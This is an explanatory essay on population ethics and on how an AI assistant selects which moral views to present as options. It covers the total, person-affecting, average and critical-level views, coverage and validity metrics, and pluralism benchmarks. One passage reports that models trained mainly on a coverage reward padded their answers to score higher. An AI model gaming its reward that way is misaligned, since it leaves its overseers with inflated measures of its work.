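# Selecting which population-ethical views an AI assistant presents as options

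## Population ethics and the conditional answer

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, and who they will be. Most moral reasoning takes the people as given and concerns how to treat them, an assumption that fails in many ordinary decisions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples in *Population axiology*: whether to have another child, how to divide life-saving resources between the young (who might go on to have children) and the old, whether to fund condom distribution in the developing world, and how much to do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) add the risk of human extinction in *Population Ethics*, where the loss might include every generation that would have followed.

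A user might ask an AI assistant whether to have a second child, whether to give to a charity that works against engineered pandemics, or whether a government should pay for larger families. Much of a good answer is factual, but some of it depends on whether adding a happy person to the world makes the world better, and philosophers disagree about that. The assistant can avoid taking a side by giving a *conditional answer*, in which it explains what follows from each of several moral views without saying which view is right. It must still choose which views to name, and this set is its *option list*.

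### Welfare levels, and "better" against "required"

Comparing populations of different sizes requires a measure of how well lives go. The usual measure is a welfare level, a number for how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it. Lives above zero are worth living, and a life at exactly zero is neutral, either because it contains nothing good or bad or because the good and the bad cancel out. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill describe the numbers as a simplification for illustration. Philosophers also stipulate that the outcomes differ in nothing of moral importance except welfare and population size, which excludes differences such as whether people get what they deserve.

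In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applies "better" to outcomes, not to acts or persons. In this sense, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, though no one did wrong in letting it occur. "Required" applies to what people do. Someone may therefore think that a happy child would make the world better and still deny that any couple must have one. As Greaves points out, other reasons might easily override the moral reason to create a happy person, and it may be false that people must always bring about the best outcome they can.

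A case of Parfit's raises both the question of what to do and the question of which outcome is better. A couple are deciding whether to have another child. They would love the child, his life would be well worth living, and his existence would not on balance be worse for anyone else. Their own reasons for and against are so evenly matched that they cannot decide. Some people think the couple also have a moral reason to have him, which may then decide the matter. Others think they have no such reason, and add that an extra life worth living does not make the outcome better. A user who asks "should we have another child?" wants to know what to do, while most theories in population ethics directly address only which outcomes are better.

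### The total view

On the total view, one population is better than another if it has more total welfare. The value of a population of N people with average welfare Q is N × Q. A population of 100 people at level 10 and one of 200 people at level 5 are equally good, since both total 1,000.

The total view holds that happy lives are good and that more of a good thing is better, whether the extra welfare goes to people who already exist or comes from creating new ones. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that, on this view, creating a person at welfare level 100 is better than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100, because the first adds 100 to the total and the second adds only 99. The view doesn't imply that people should have as many children as possible, since on a crowded planet each new person may lower everyone else's welfare by more than their own life adds.

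The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If ten billion people each have a welfare level of 100, their total welfare is a trillion, so a population of more than a trillion people at level 1 would be better. Parfit compared this to finding the greatest mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. He found the conclusion very hard to accept, and so have many others since.

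Defenders of the total view reply that the intuition is unreliable. People have little grasp of how large a trillion is, they may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one, and they may imagine themselves as members of one population or the other. A growing number of ethicists accept the conclusion outright. Rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that most people think there is some obligation to improve the world, at least when doing so breaks no other moral rule and requires little sacrifice. Anyone who thinks so needs some account of which populations are better.

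### Narveson's slogan

The other view in the simplest option list goes back to Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), in which he attacked the inference from "if x were born, x would be happy" to "x ought to be born". He argued that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, so before the birth there is no x to whom anyone could owe a happy life. Six years later he put the idea in a form that is now widely quoted: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

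In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit read this as a claim about the form a principle of doing good should take. An impersonal principle might be that people should increase happiness, while a person-affecting one might be that it is better to do what affects people for the better. The name is still used, and in this report a person-affecting view is one on which creating a happy person is, other things equal, neither required nor an improvement.

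Narveson's own position is milder than the slogan. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written decades later, he still denies that creating people benefits them, because there is no one there to receive the benefit. But he answers "of course!" to the question of whether a future child's happiness is a good reason to have it. He denies only that others are entitled to insist on it. He divides morality into demands, which society may back with punishment, and ideals, which it may only encourage with praise, and he holds that the happiness of merely possible people cannot ground a demand. So he agrees with the total view that it would be good for Parfit's couple to have the child, but denies that they have a duty to do so. An assistant that cites him for the claim that extra happy lives add nothing of value would misrepresent him.

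Others think the neutrality itself is a mistake. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer finds no adequate defence of the idea that adding miserable people is bad while adding happy people is not good. He concludes that humanity has about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

### Ten people on an island

A small example illustrates the disagreement. Ten people live on an island, each at welfare level 50. They can stay as they are (outcome S, for small) or bring twenty new people into existence (outcome L, for large). Growth would stretch the island's resources, so the original ten would each fall to 45, and the newcomers would each live at 10, which is modest but well above zero.

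| Outcome | Original ten | Newcomers | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (stay) | 10 people at 50 | none | 500 |
| L (grow) | 10 people at 45 | 20 people at 10 | 650 |

On the total view, L is better, by 650 to 500. The original ten lose 50 units between them, and the newcomers add 200. L would still be better if the newcomers' lives were much worse, as long as each were worth more than 2.5 units.

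On a simple person-affecting view, S is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to reach this verdict, which is to disregard the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes. That removes the twenty newcomers and leaves a comparison between ten people at 50 and the same ten at 45. Growth makes the existing islanders worse off, and no one else has a claim to be created. Raising the newcomers' welfare from 10 to 1,000 would not change the verdict, because their welfare is not counted.

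The main question is therefore whether the 200 units count at all. How much they should count relative to the islanders' loss is a question only for someone who has already given up strict neutrality. The case also involves only thirty people, so doubts about intuitions involving a trillion people do not apply to it.

Suppose the islanders ask an assistant what to do. It could give a conditional answer with two options. If the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist counts just as much as the islanders' own, L is the better outcome, because the newcomers would gain more than the ten islanders would lose. If instead there is no reason to create people merely because they would be happy, the islanders should stay at S, because growth would make each of them worse off and no one would be deprived by never having existed. The first option concerns which outcome is better and the second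 concerns what to do, so a careful assistant would add that L's being better does not by itself oblige anyone to have children.

The same two views diverge on questions with more at stake. On the total view, extinction would destroy an astronomically large amount of future welfare, so preventing it is among the most important things anyone could fund. On a standard person-affecting view, as Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill explain, preventing extinction still has value because it would save the lives of people alive today, but the absence of later generations is not in itself a loss. Either half of the answer could reasonably sway a donor choosing between a pandemic charity and a malaria charity.

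### Why answer this way

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a spectrum of AI systems, from a wholly obedient tool, which he compares to a hammer, to an agent with goals entirely its own. He wants something in between. He thinks an AI should help people reflect on their values when they face ethical questions, but that it should not, at least for now, announce that Kantianism (the moral theory descended from Immanuel Kant) is true.

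MacAskill sketches four replies an AI might give to someone with an ethical question. It could call the matter one of personal opinion and tell the user to look into their heart. It could decline to advise. It could set out the arguments considered by people who have thought about the issue, or it could offer to work through the considerations with the user. The conditional answer belongs with the third reply. MacAskill guesses that market pressure is roughly the same for all four, but that the choice could still make a real difference to what people end up believing.

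Scale is a large part of the case for restraint. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) observe in *The importance of AI character* that a small effect in any one conversation could become enormous across hundreds of millions of them. They want AI to encourage careful thought about values without locking users into a narrow worldview. They also note that people often arrive with only weak views. Their example is a user who asks how to vote, but the point seems likely to hold at least as strongly for population ethics, which few people have had occasion to think about. An assistant that simply told such users that L is better might persuade many of them, even though specialists remain divided.

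The opposite worry is that listing views is too little. Forethought's *AI for decision advice*, from the research group where MacAskill works, recommends that AI advisers question how a decision is framed and point out ethical considerations the person may have missed, without applying pressure. On the island, that might mean asking whether a slower plan for growth would leave the newcomers better off than 10. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and wants AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. That proposal is about handing over high-stakes decisions, so it is only indirectly relevant to what an assistant should tell a user. Still, an assistant that can weigh the arguments would be holding something back if it only recited two positions.

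This seems a fair criticism of a bare list, and an assistant can answer much of it by giving the reasons for each view and asking which the user finds persuasive. The choice of views then matters more, because a user with no settled opinion will tend to reason within the options supplied, and one who already holds an omitted view may conclude that it is not a serious one.

Population ethics includes more than two views. Greaves surveys five families of theory, including the total view and the person-affecting views, and the person-affecting family itself contains several rival theories. New theories are also still appearing. MacAskill remarks in the interview on how few theories of this kind anyone has proposed, and two days after it appeared he published his own in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). His theory holds that lives that closely resemble existing ones add less and less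 value. The two-view answer to the islanders is clear and sets out a real disagreement, but it doesn't explain why it presents these two views and no others.

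## What it means to offer a view as an option

An assistant can recommend a moral view, report that some people hold it, or mention it only to set it aside, and a user would take something different from each. We need to define more exactly what counts as including a view before we can compare option lists or say that a view is missing from one.

An assistant offers a view as an option when it does three things. It states the view in terms that people who hold it would accept. It works out what the view implies for the user's question. It also leaves the view open, so that a user who adopts it can act on those implications without going against anything else in the answer. Telling the islanders that "some philosophers care mainly about people who already exist" omits the second step, because the islanders still don't know what those philosophers would have them do.

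### Endorsement, weight, order and dismissal

An assistant can offer a view as an option without endorsing it. It could list five views and say which one it finds most convincing, or list the same five and keep its opinion to itself. But including a view does commit the assistant to the weaker claim that a sensible person might act on it.

A view's weight is how much it counts once it is on the list. Suppose an assistant tries to combine the two views on the island into one recommendation. On the total view, growing (L) is better than staying (S) by 150 units. On the simple person-affecting view, S is better by 50 units, which is what the original ten would lose under L. Let p be the probability the assistant gives to the total view, and assume that units are comparable across the two views, which many philosophers would dispute. The assistant would then recommend L when 150p > 50(1 − p),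 or p > 1/4. So an assistant that gave the total view 30% would recommend L, while one that gave it 20% would recommend S, even though both had the same views on their lists.

The weights can also depend on how the assistant counts views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on AI systems that represent people with different values, warn that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their mind. On the island, equal weights for the total view and one person-affecting view give each half the weight, and L wins. If the assistant lists four versions of the person-affecting view, all favouring S, the total view's share falls to a fifth and S wins. An assistant that only says what follows from each view avoids the problem in this form, because it never adds up the verdicts.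 But a user who notices that four of the five options favour staying might still add them up.

Users may also take the first view in a list as the standard one and the last as an afterthought. An assistant can reduce this effect, without changing which views it lists, by varying the order or telling the user that the order means nothing.

An assistant that mentions a view only to dismiss it has not offered it as an option. For example, it might write that a few people think only suffering matters, but that this is too extreme to guide a decision. Someone who checked the answer only for mentions of views would wrongly conclude that it offered a negative view (one that gives suffering more weight than happiness, or counts only suffering). The dismissal may be justified, and the user can see it and argue with it, which they cannot do if the assistant leaves the view out without comment.

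### Which views qualify

Researchers who study such lists have mostly used a definition from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values, and the *Roadmap* distinguishes three forms of it. A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as some population would, so if 60% of people favoured growth on the island, it would recommend growth in about 60% of conversations. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A conditional answer with a complete option list would be Overton-pluralistic.

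The definition depends on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They also allow for further top-down restrictions, such as safety.

The "or" joins two tests, one about the case for a view and the other about how many people accept it. A view can easily pass one and fail the other. Few people outside philosophy have heard of the critical-level view, on which a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds a set level above zero, but philosophers have argued for it in detail. Conversely, many people might share a judgement about creating people that contradicts something else they believe. Both get onto the list because a view has to pass only one test, and replacing "or" with "and" would exclude them both.

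Both tests are also imprecise. Sorensen and colleagues don't say how much evidence counts as suggestive, or what share of which population counts as a significant swath. For a moral view, it isn't even obvious what would count as evidence. The usual candidates are arguments and intuitions about cases, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust the intuitions.

They also use "or" in defining a *correct* answer, as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. Oddly, if nearly everyone thought that the islanders should stay as they are, S would count as the correct answer and the assistant would not need a list, however good the philosophical case for L.

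A separate difficulty is that a developer could use the top-down restrictions to remove a view that passes both tests. Antinatalism, the position that bringing people into existence is wrong or always harmful, is a likely candidate, because a developer might worry about its effect on a user in distress. Concern for the user's safety may justify caution in such a conversation, but it has no bearing on whether the view is reasonable.

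#### The same dispute in education

Teachers face a version of this problem when they decide whether to present a question as open. Philosophers of education distinguish two criteria for calling a question controversial. The *behavioural criterion* counts a question as controversial if substantial numbers of people disagree about it. The *epistemic criterion*, which goes back to Robert Dearden, counts it as controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He thinks a central aim of education is to help students form beliefs based on reasons, and a teacher who followed the behavioural criterion would have to present a settled question as open whenever enough people denied the answer. One of his examples is homosexuality. Many people disagree about whether it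 is morally permissible, but Hand considers the arguments against it so weak that teachers should treat its permissibility as settled.

These criteria correspond closely to the two halves of the definition of a reasonable answer. Hand's argument is a reason not to list a view just because it is popular. The argument is weaker in population ethics than in his example, because specialists haven't settled the matter, so an assistant can seldom claim that a popular view goes against reason. The criteria are for deciding whether a teacher should treat a topic as open. An assistant that has already decided to do so must still choose among the answers, so it would have to apply the criterion to each view separately.

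#### Due weight

Wikipedia's editors make the same choice under a policy of *due weight*, by which an article should represent all significant viewpoints that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors give a minority view less space than the majority view and generally leave out the view of a tiny minority, except in an article about that view. The policy requires them to disregard how common a view is among the general public. In population ethics the reliable sources are mostly academic, so due weight comes close to a test of *standing*, meaning how seriously philosophers who work on the subject take a view.

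An assistant could borrow the rule, but the rule combines two decisions, whether to include a view and how much space to give it. Proportional space suits an encyclopedia article of several thousand words. In a short conditional answer, a view with a twentieth of the literature would get half a sentence, enough to name it but not to state it and apply it to the island.

A simpler way to convey the balance of opinion is to state each view fairly and then say how much support it has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for *false balance*, where an even-handed presentation makes a marginal position look as strong as the leading one. They caution that the language models of the time were poor at stating how much support a view has.

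### Coverage and validity

Once someone has settled on a *reference set*, the views that ought to be on the list according to some stated test, they can score an actual list against it. Wu and Bodhwani give two measures:

- **Coverage** is the number of listed views that belong to the reference set, divided by the size of the reference set.
- **Validity** is the same number divided by the length of the list.

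An assistant has low coverage if it omits views it should have offered, and low validity if it offers views that don't belong. Both measures are necessary because an assistant can always raise its coverage by listing more views, good or bad.

Suppose the reference set for the island contains six views: total, average, critical-level, variable-value, person-affecting and negative. (On the average view, a population is better if its welfare per person is higher. On a variable-value view, extra lives add less value as the population grows.) List A is the two-view answer, with the total view and a person-affecting view. List B adds the average view, the critical-level view, and a "headcount" view on which more people are always better, however badly they live. Someone who applies a stricter test might include only the total, person-affecting and negative views in the reference set.

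| | Coverage, six-view set | Validity, six-view set | Coverage, three-view set | Validity, three-view set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A (2 views) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| List B (5 views) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Measured against the six-view set, B is more complete than A and has one mistaken entry, but measured against the three-view set, it covers no more than A and most of its entries don't belong. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the reference set. Wu and Bodhwani write that what a score measures depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and how those judges handled their own disagreements. Their own reference set consists of viewpoints that people "actually support or regard as defensible", so a view can again qualify through either popularity or merit.

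Scoring also requires deciding when two descriptions refer to the same view. "Maximise total welfare" and "a larger sum of happiness is better" both describe the total view, so an assistant that lists them separately has listed one view twice. Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing such duplicates before counting.

Views that agree on one case may disagree when the facts change, so covering the possible verdicts is not enough. The islanders have only two choices, and list A includes one view in favour of each. The average view, like the person-affecting view, favours S, since average welfare is 50 there and only about 22 in L. If the newcomers would live at 1,000 instead of 10, the average in L would be about 682 and the average view would favour L, while the simple person-affecting view would still favour S. An islander drawn to the average view who had seen only list A might have settled for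 the person-affecting view because it supports S, and would then draw the wrong conclusion from the better forecast.

### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by asking people whether they found their own views in a model's answers. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on political topics such as healthcare, climate policy and free speech, and 45 on values in areas such as work, religion and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 participants, who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

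The researchers used the votes to build the reference set of viewpoints. An algorithm grouped people who tended to agree and disagree with the same statements, choosing the number of groups separately for each question, and each group counted as one viewpoint. The model's answer covered a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). On a question about gun control they found six viewpoints, so an answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if those two groups made up two thirds of the participants.

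The models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint on every question. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69, so all eight missed some of the same viewpoints.

These figures probably understate how often a view appeared in the answers at all. A participant who found their view in the text but thought it was badly expressed could give it a 3, and if the rest of the group agreed, the researchers would record the view as missing. This may have happened with large groups. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by their number of adherents, seven of the eight models did worse than an answer that represented only the largest group. It seems unlikely that the models kept omitting the majority view.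 Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, whose members don't all agree on whether an answer represents them. This strict standard has some appeal for an option list, since a view that its own holders don't recognise fails the first condition for inclusion.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers' explanation is that a single centrist answer can look neutral while omitting minority views, whereas an answer that includes more views may seem biased to readers. This is plausible, but with only seven models and fifteen questions, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Still, the result is a reason to check the list itself rather than rely on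 whether it seems neutral.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) report newer scores in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They explicitly prompted GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, to give several perspectives, and it scored 0.44. They used an adjusted version of the benchmark with another AI model as the judge, so the score isn't directly comparable with the human ratings. It gives little sign that asking for more perspectives is enough to produce a complete list.

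Fu and colleagues also trained small models to cover more viewpoints. When they rewarded a model mainly for coverage, its answers grew longer as training went on, because extra text raised the chance of matching something in the reference set. Adding a reward for distinct perspectives kept the length stable without reducing coverage. A developer who trained an assistant only on coverage of population-ethical views should expect similar padding, perhaps with the same person-affecting view presented under four different names.

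It is unclear how far any of this applies to population ethics. The OvertonBench questions are political and personal, and most participants could state a view on them in a few sentences. Many people have never considered whether an extra happy life makes the world better. Groups built from their votes might reflect first reactions, and could easily leave out views that people rarely arrive at on their own, such as the critical-level view.

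### Asking each side whether the answer is fair

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also relies on the judgement of people who hold the views, but he uses it to choose between answers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he proposes surveying people on each side of a controversy about whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, then choosing the answer with the highest approval rate that all sides share. He calls this *maximum equal approval*. By this standard, an answer that 60% of each side approves is better than one approved by 90% of one side and 30% of the other. Stray presents the idea as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

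The approval rate shared by both sides may be low on heated topics. Stray's guess is that the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side. People are probably less partisan about the total view, so an answer about it might win more approval. The method would also expose some common errors in how views are described. For example, if the list described the person-affecting view as "only people alive today matter", its holders would reject the description, since they typically care about future people who will exist whatever anyone does.

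The method helps less in deciding who the sides are. Stray wants to represent only "significant" positions, meaning those that many people hold or that are perhaps consequential for many people. He calls this choice perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal. He also thinks it practical to survey only a few groups, maybe three to five. Maximum equal approval therefore tests the wording of a list after someone has chosen its members. Stray's criterion for choosing them is close to the behavioural one, whereas Wikipedia's editors rely on published sources. These criteria could easily produce different lists in a field where most of the views come from academic journals.

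Stray thinks an AI system needn't argue for a flat earth when most people ask about the planet's shape, but should include the best arguments for it when the user is a flat-earther, because leaving out the user's own perspective would be disrespectful. This suggestion applies directly to option lists, though views in population ethics have far better support than a flat earth. If a user tells an assistant that they think only suffering counts, that is a reason to include the negative view alongside competing views.

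### What the developers ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under this constitution, Claude should by default try to present several points of view on political and social topics where there is no consensus on the facts or the moral question. It should also give the best case for most viewpoints on request, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

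This guidance favours a conditional answer on whether to fund larger families, because the question is political and there is no moral consensus about the value of creating people. But Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus matters. If it means consensus among philosophers, the assistant should presumably present their views, though the list might be quite different if it means consensus among the public.

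Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic describes ethics as an open field of inquiry, comparable to unresolved problems in physics or mathematics. It wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions and to take moral intuitions seriously as data, even when nobody can justify them systematically. This would count against dropping a view merely because its holders lack a complete theory. Anthropic admits that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions, and says it aims for value judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with. That aim might count against offering a view such as antinatalism, which many people find repellent.

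OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The company announced a revised edition, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). The most relevant value here is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences and to help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

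An assistant that follows this guidance should let a prospective parent choose among views, rather than infer that the parent holds a person-affecting view and answer only on that basis. The guidance gives a reason to list several views but leaves the model to judge which ones. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier edition addressed omissions more directly, by prohibiting the assistant from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. A developer applying such a rule to the islanders would still have to decide which perspectives are key.

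Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, and so are of little help with hard cases. A worked example from population ethics might be more useful, since a model would have to make a choice that people could reasonably dispute.

### Views without the people who hold them

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that Overton pluralism treats disagreement as a matter of listing acceptable viewpoints. They argue that it is hard to decide which viewpoints are acceptable, that viewpoints shift over time, and that a list strips away people's reasons and circumstances, leaving "decontextualized statements". They propose tying each perspective to a social role. In a hospital, for example, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and rely on different evidence, and a model could reason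 from each position in turn.

The complaint about lost context is partly justified in population ethics. Narveson's slogan, quoted alone, sounds like a stronger claim than he makes. The islanders also can't judge whether they agree with a view from a bare entry such as "person-affecting: stay".

But roles seem a poor remedy here. Moral views about creating people don't correspond to occupations or institutions. A doctor and a parent may both accept the total view, and two parents may disagree about it. More seriously, the twenty newcomers on the island have no role, because they don't exist yet. An assistant that reasoned only from the positions of actual islanders would tend to leave out the newcomers' welfare, but the total view and the person-affecting view disagree about whether to count it. The assistant could appoint someone to speak for possible people, but this would already concede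 something to the total view.

It makes more sense to give a reason for holding each view and a reason for doubting it. The two-view answer already gives a reason for holding the person-affecting view, that nobody is deprived by never having existed. The assistant could add that the verdict would be the same however good the new people's lives were, which some people find hard to accept.

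## Average, critical-level and variable-value views

The two-view answer to the islanders leaves out three kinds of view that, like the total view, rank whole populations by how well everyone in them lives. All three agree with the total view when the number of people is fixed. If the ten islanders were only deciding how to divide a harvest among themselves, each view would rank highest the division that produced the most welfare. As Greaves points out, wanting to maximise the welfare of a fixed population therefore doesn't commit someone to any one of these views. The views differ on the value of adding a person, and philosophers developed the alternatives to the total view mainly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

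### The average view

The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, Q, alone, so S (50) ranks above L (about 21.7). L would rank higher only if the newcomers' welfare were above 52.5, which is higher than the islanders' welfare now.

The average view has some intuitive appeal. *Sum of averages* points out that a population with very high average wellbeing must include many people living great lives, whereas a high total might only mean that the population is large. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of lives at level 1 can raise an average above 1. According to *How important is population ethics* (2014), many economists simply assume it.

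The best-known objection to the average view concerns bad lives. Suppose the ten islanders live at −50, which is much worse than not existing, and could create twenty people who would live at −40. The average would rise from −50 to about −43, so the average view implies that adding twenty miserable people would make the world better. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) quotes Parfit's version, in which sadistic tyrants torment almost everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. The average view implies that people ought to have the children.

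The view also has odd results when lives are good. In another of Parfit's cases, Adam and Eve live at welfare level 100 and can create a hundred people at level 99 at no loss to themselves. The average would fall to about 99, so on the average view this would be a change for the worse. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, objects that quantity seems to have some value, especially when there are only two people.

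Philosophers usually take the average over everyone who ever lives, including the dead. The figures of 50 and 21.7 therefore assume that nobody lived on the island before the present ten. Suppose that a hundred earlier islanders lived at −20. The average would then be about −13.6 under S and −10.4 under L, so L would be better. With a hundred predecessors, L is better whenever their average welfare was below 3.25. The islanders would therefore need to know how well their predecessors lived before deciding whether to grow. In a similar objection that Sider describes, whether it is right to create a happy hermit, who will never meet anyone, depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

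The name "average view" covers several theories. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, counts six, which differ in whether they sum or average across people and across times, and in which order. Two of them are close to what most philosophers mean. One adds up the happiness in each life and then averages across lives. The other averages happiness across the people alive at each moment and then adds up the results over time.

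These two kinds of view can rank the island outcomes differently. Suppose the newcomers would be a later generation, born after the original ten had died, and all the lives would be equally long. Averaging across lives still gives 50 for S and 21.7 for L, so S is better. Adding up the averages of successive generations gives 50 for S and 45 + 10 = 55 for L, so L is better. *Sum of averages* proposes a view of the second kind. On that view the Egyptians are irrelevant, because nothing anyone does now changes the averages of ancient times.

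Each version has its own problems. Hurka imagines a world in which nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900. Averaging moment by moment requires killing that person, even though they are very happy, because their presence lowers the average from then on. Averaging across whole lives avoids this, since killing the person would only make one of the lives worse. But if past lives had contained 100,000 units each and future ones would contain only 90,000, averaging across whole lives would require humanity to stop having children.

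### The critical-level view

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed the critical-level view in 1984 and later developed it with Walter Bossert. On this view, each person adds their welfare minus a fixed critical level, c, to the value of the population, so N people with average welfare Q have a total value of N × (Q − c). When c is zero, this is the total view. Proponents set c above zero, so a life with welfare between zero and c is good for the person living it but makes the population worse.

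On the island, S scores 500 − 10c and L scores 650 − 30c, so L is better if c is below 7.5 and S is better if it is above. If c = 5, L scores 500 and S scores 450. If c = 20, L scores 50 and S scores 300. If c is between 7.5 and 10, each newcomer still improves the outcome, but together they add less than the 50 units that the original ten lose.

The critical-level view keeps an attractive feature of the total view, which is that the value of adding a person depends only on how well that person lives. How well the ancient Egyptians lived makes no difference to the value of adding someone today. The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, provided the critical level c is higher than the level of a life barely worth living. Each such life then has negative value, so a vast population of them is very bad.

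That negative value also leads to the view's best-known problem, which Arrhenius calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*. When nobody else's welfare is affected, it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. Suppose c is 20 and the original ten people stay at 50 whatever happens. Twenty newcomers at level 10 would each contribute 10 − 20 = −10, or −200 altogether. One newcomer at −100, whose life is a torment, would contribute −100 − 20 = −120. The population scores 180 with the tormented person and 100 with the twenty modestly happy people, so on this view it is better to add the tormented person.

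Adding n people at a positive level x below c lowers the value by n(c − x), and adding m people at −y lowers it by m(y + c). For any positive c, a large enough n makes the first loss greater. If c = 5, for example, adding 106 people at level 4 lowers the value more than adding one person at −100.

Arrhenius also derives a stronger version, in which one population contains only happy people and the other only miserable people. With c = 20, ten people at −100 score −1,200, while 121 people at level 10 score −1,210. So on the critical-level view, a world where everyone has a life worth living can be worse than a world where everyone is in torment. The average view doesn't imply this, since an average of positive numbers is always higher than an average of negative ones.

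Greaves describes the choice of c as a dilemma. If c is low, the view implies something much like the Repugnant Conclusion. With c = 5, for example, a population of 451 people at level 6 is better than ten people at 50. If c is high, lives just above it may be good enough that such trades no longer seem repugnant, but then adding some quite good lives counts as making things worse. Setting c at 7 or 8 would lessen both problems without removing either. In the island case, the verdict changes at c = 7.5.

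### Critical ranges

It is hard to believe that adding a person stops being bad and starts being good at one exact level. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, observes that on a critical-level view, losing a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and gaining a hangnail's worth of pain could move a life from above the critical level to below it. Enough lives just above that level would outweigh any number of wonderful lives, and enough lives just below it would be worse than any number of awful ones.

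A critical-range view replaces the single level with an interval. One population is better than another only if it is better for every value of c in the interval. If different values of c give different rankings, neither population is better and they aren't equally good either. Philosophers call such populations *incommensurable*. Much of the view's appeal comes from what the philosopher John Broome called the intuition of neutrality. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) quotes his remark that "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral".

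With a range from 0 to 5, L is better than S because it scores higher at every level in the range. With a range from 10 to 20, S is better. With a range from 0 to 20, neither is better, so the view gives the islanders no ranking to act on.

*Population Ethics* describes the advantages of starting the range at zero and ending it where lives become clearly worthwhile. Adding a happy person is then never worse than adding a miserable one, so the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow, and neither does the Repugnant Conclusion. But many people think a world of excellent lives is definitely better than a vast world of lives barely worth living, whereas on the critical-range view the two are merely incommensurable.

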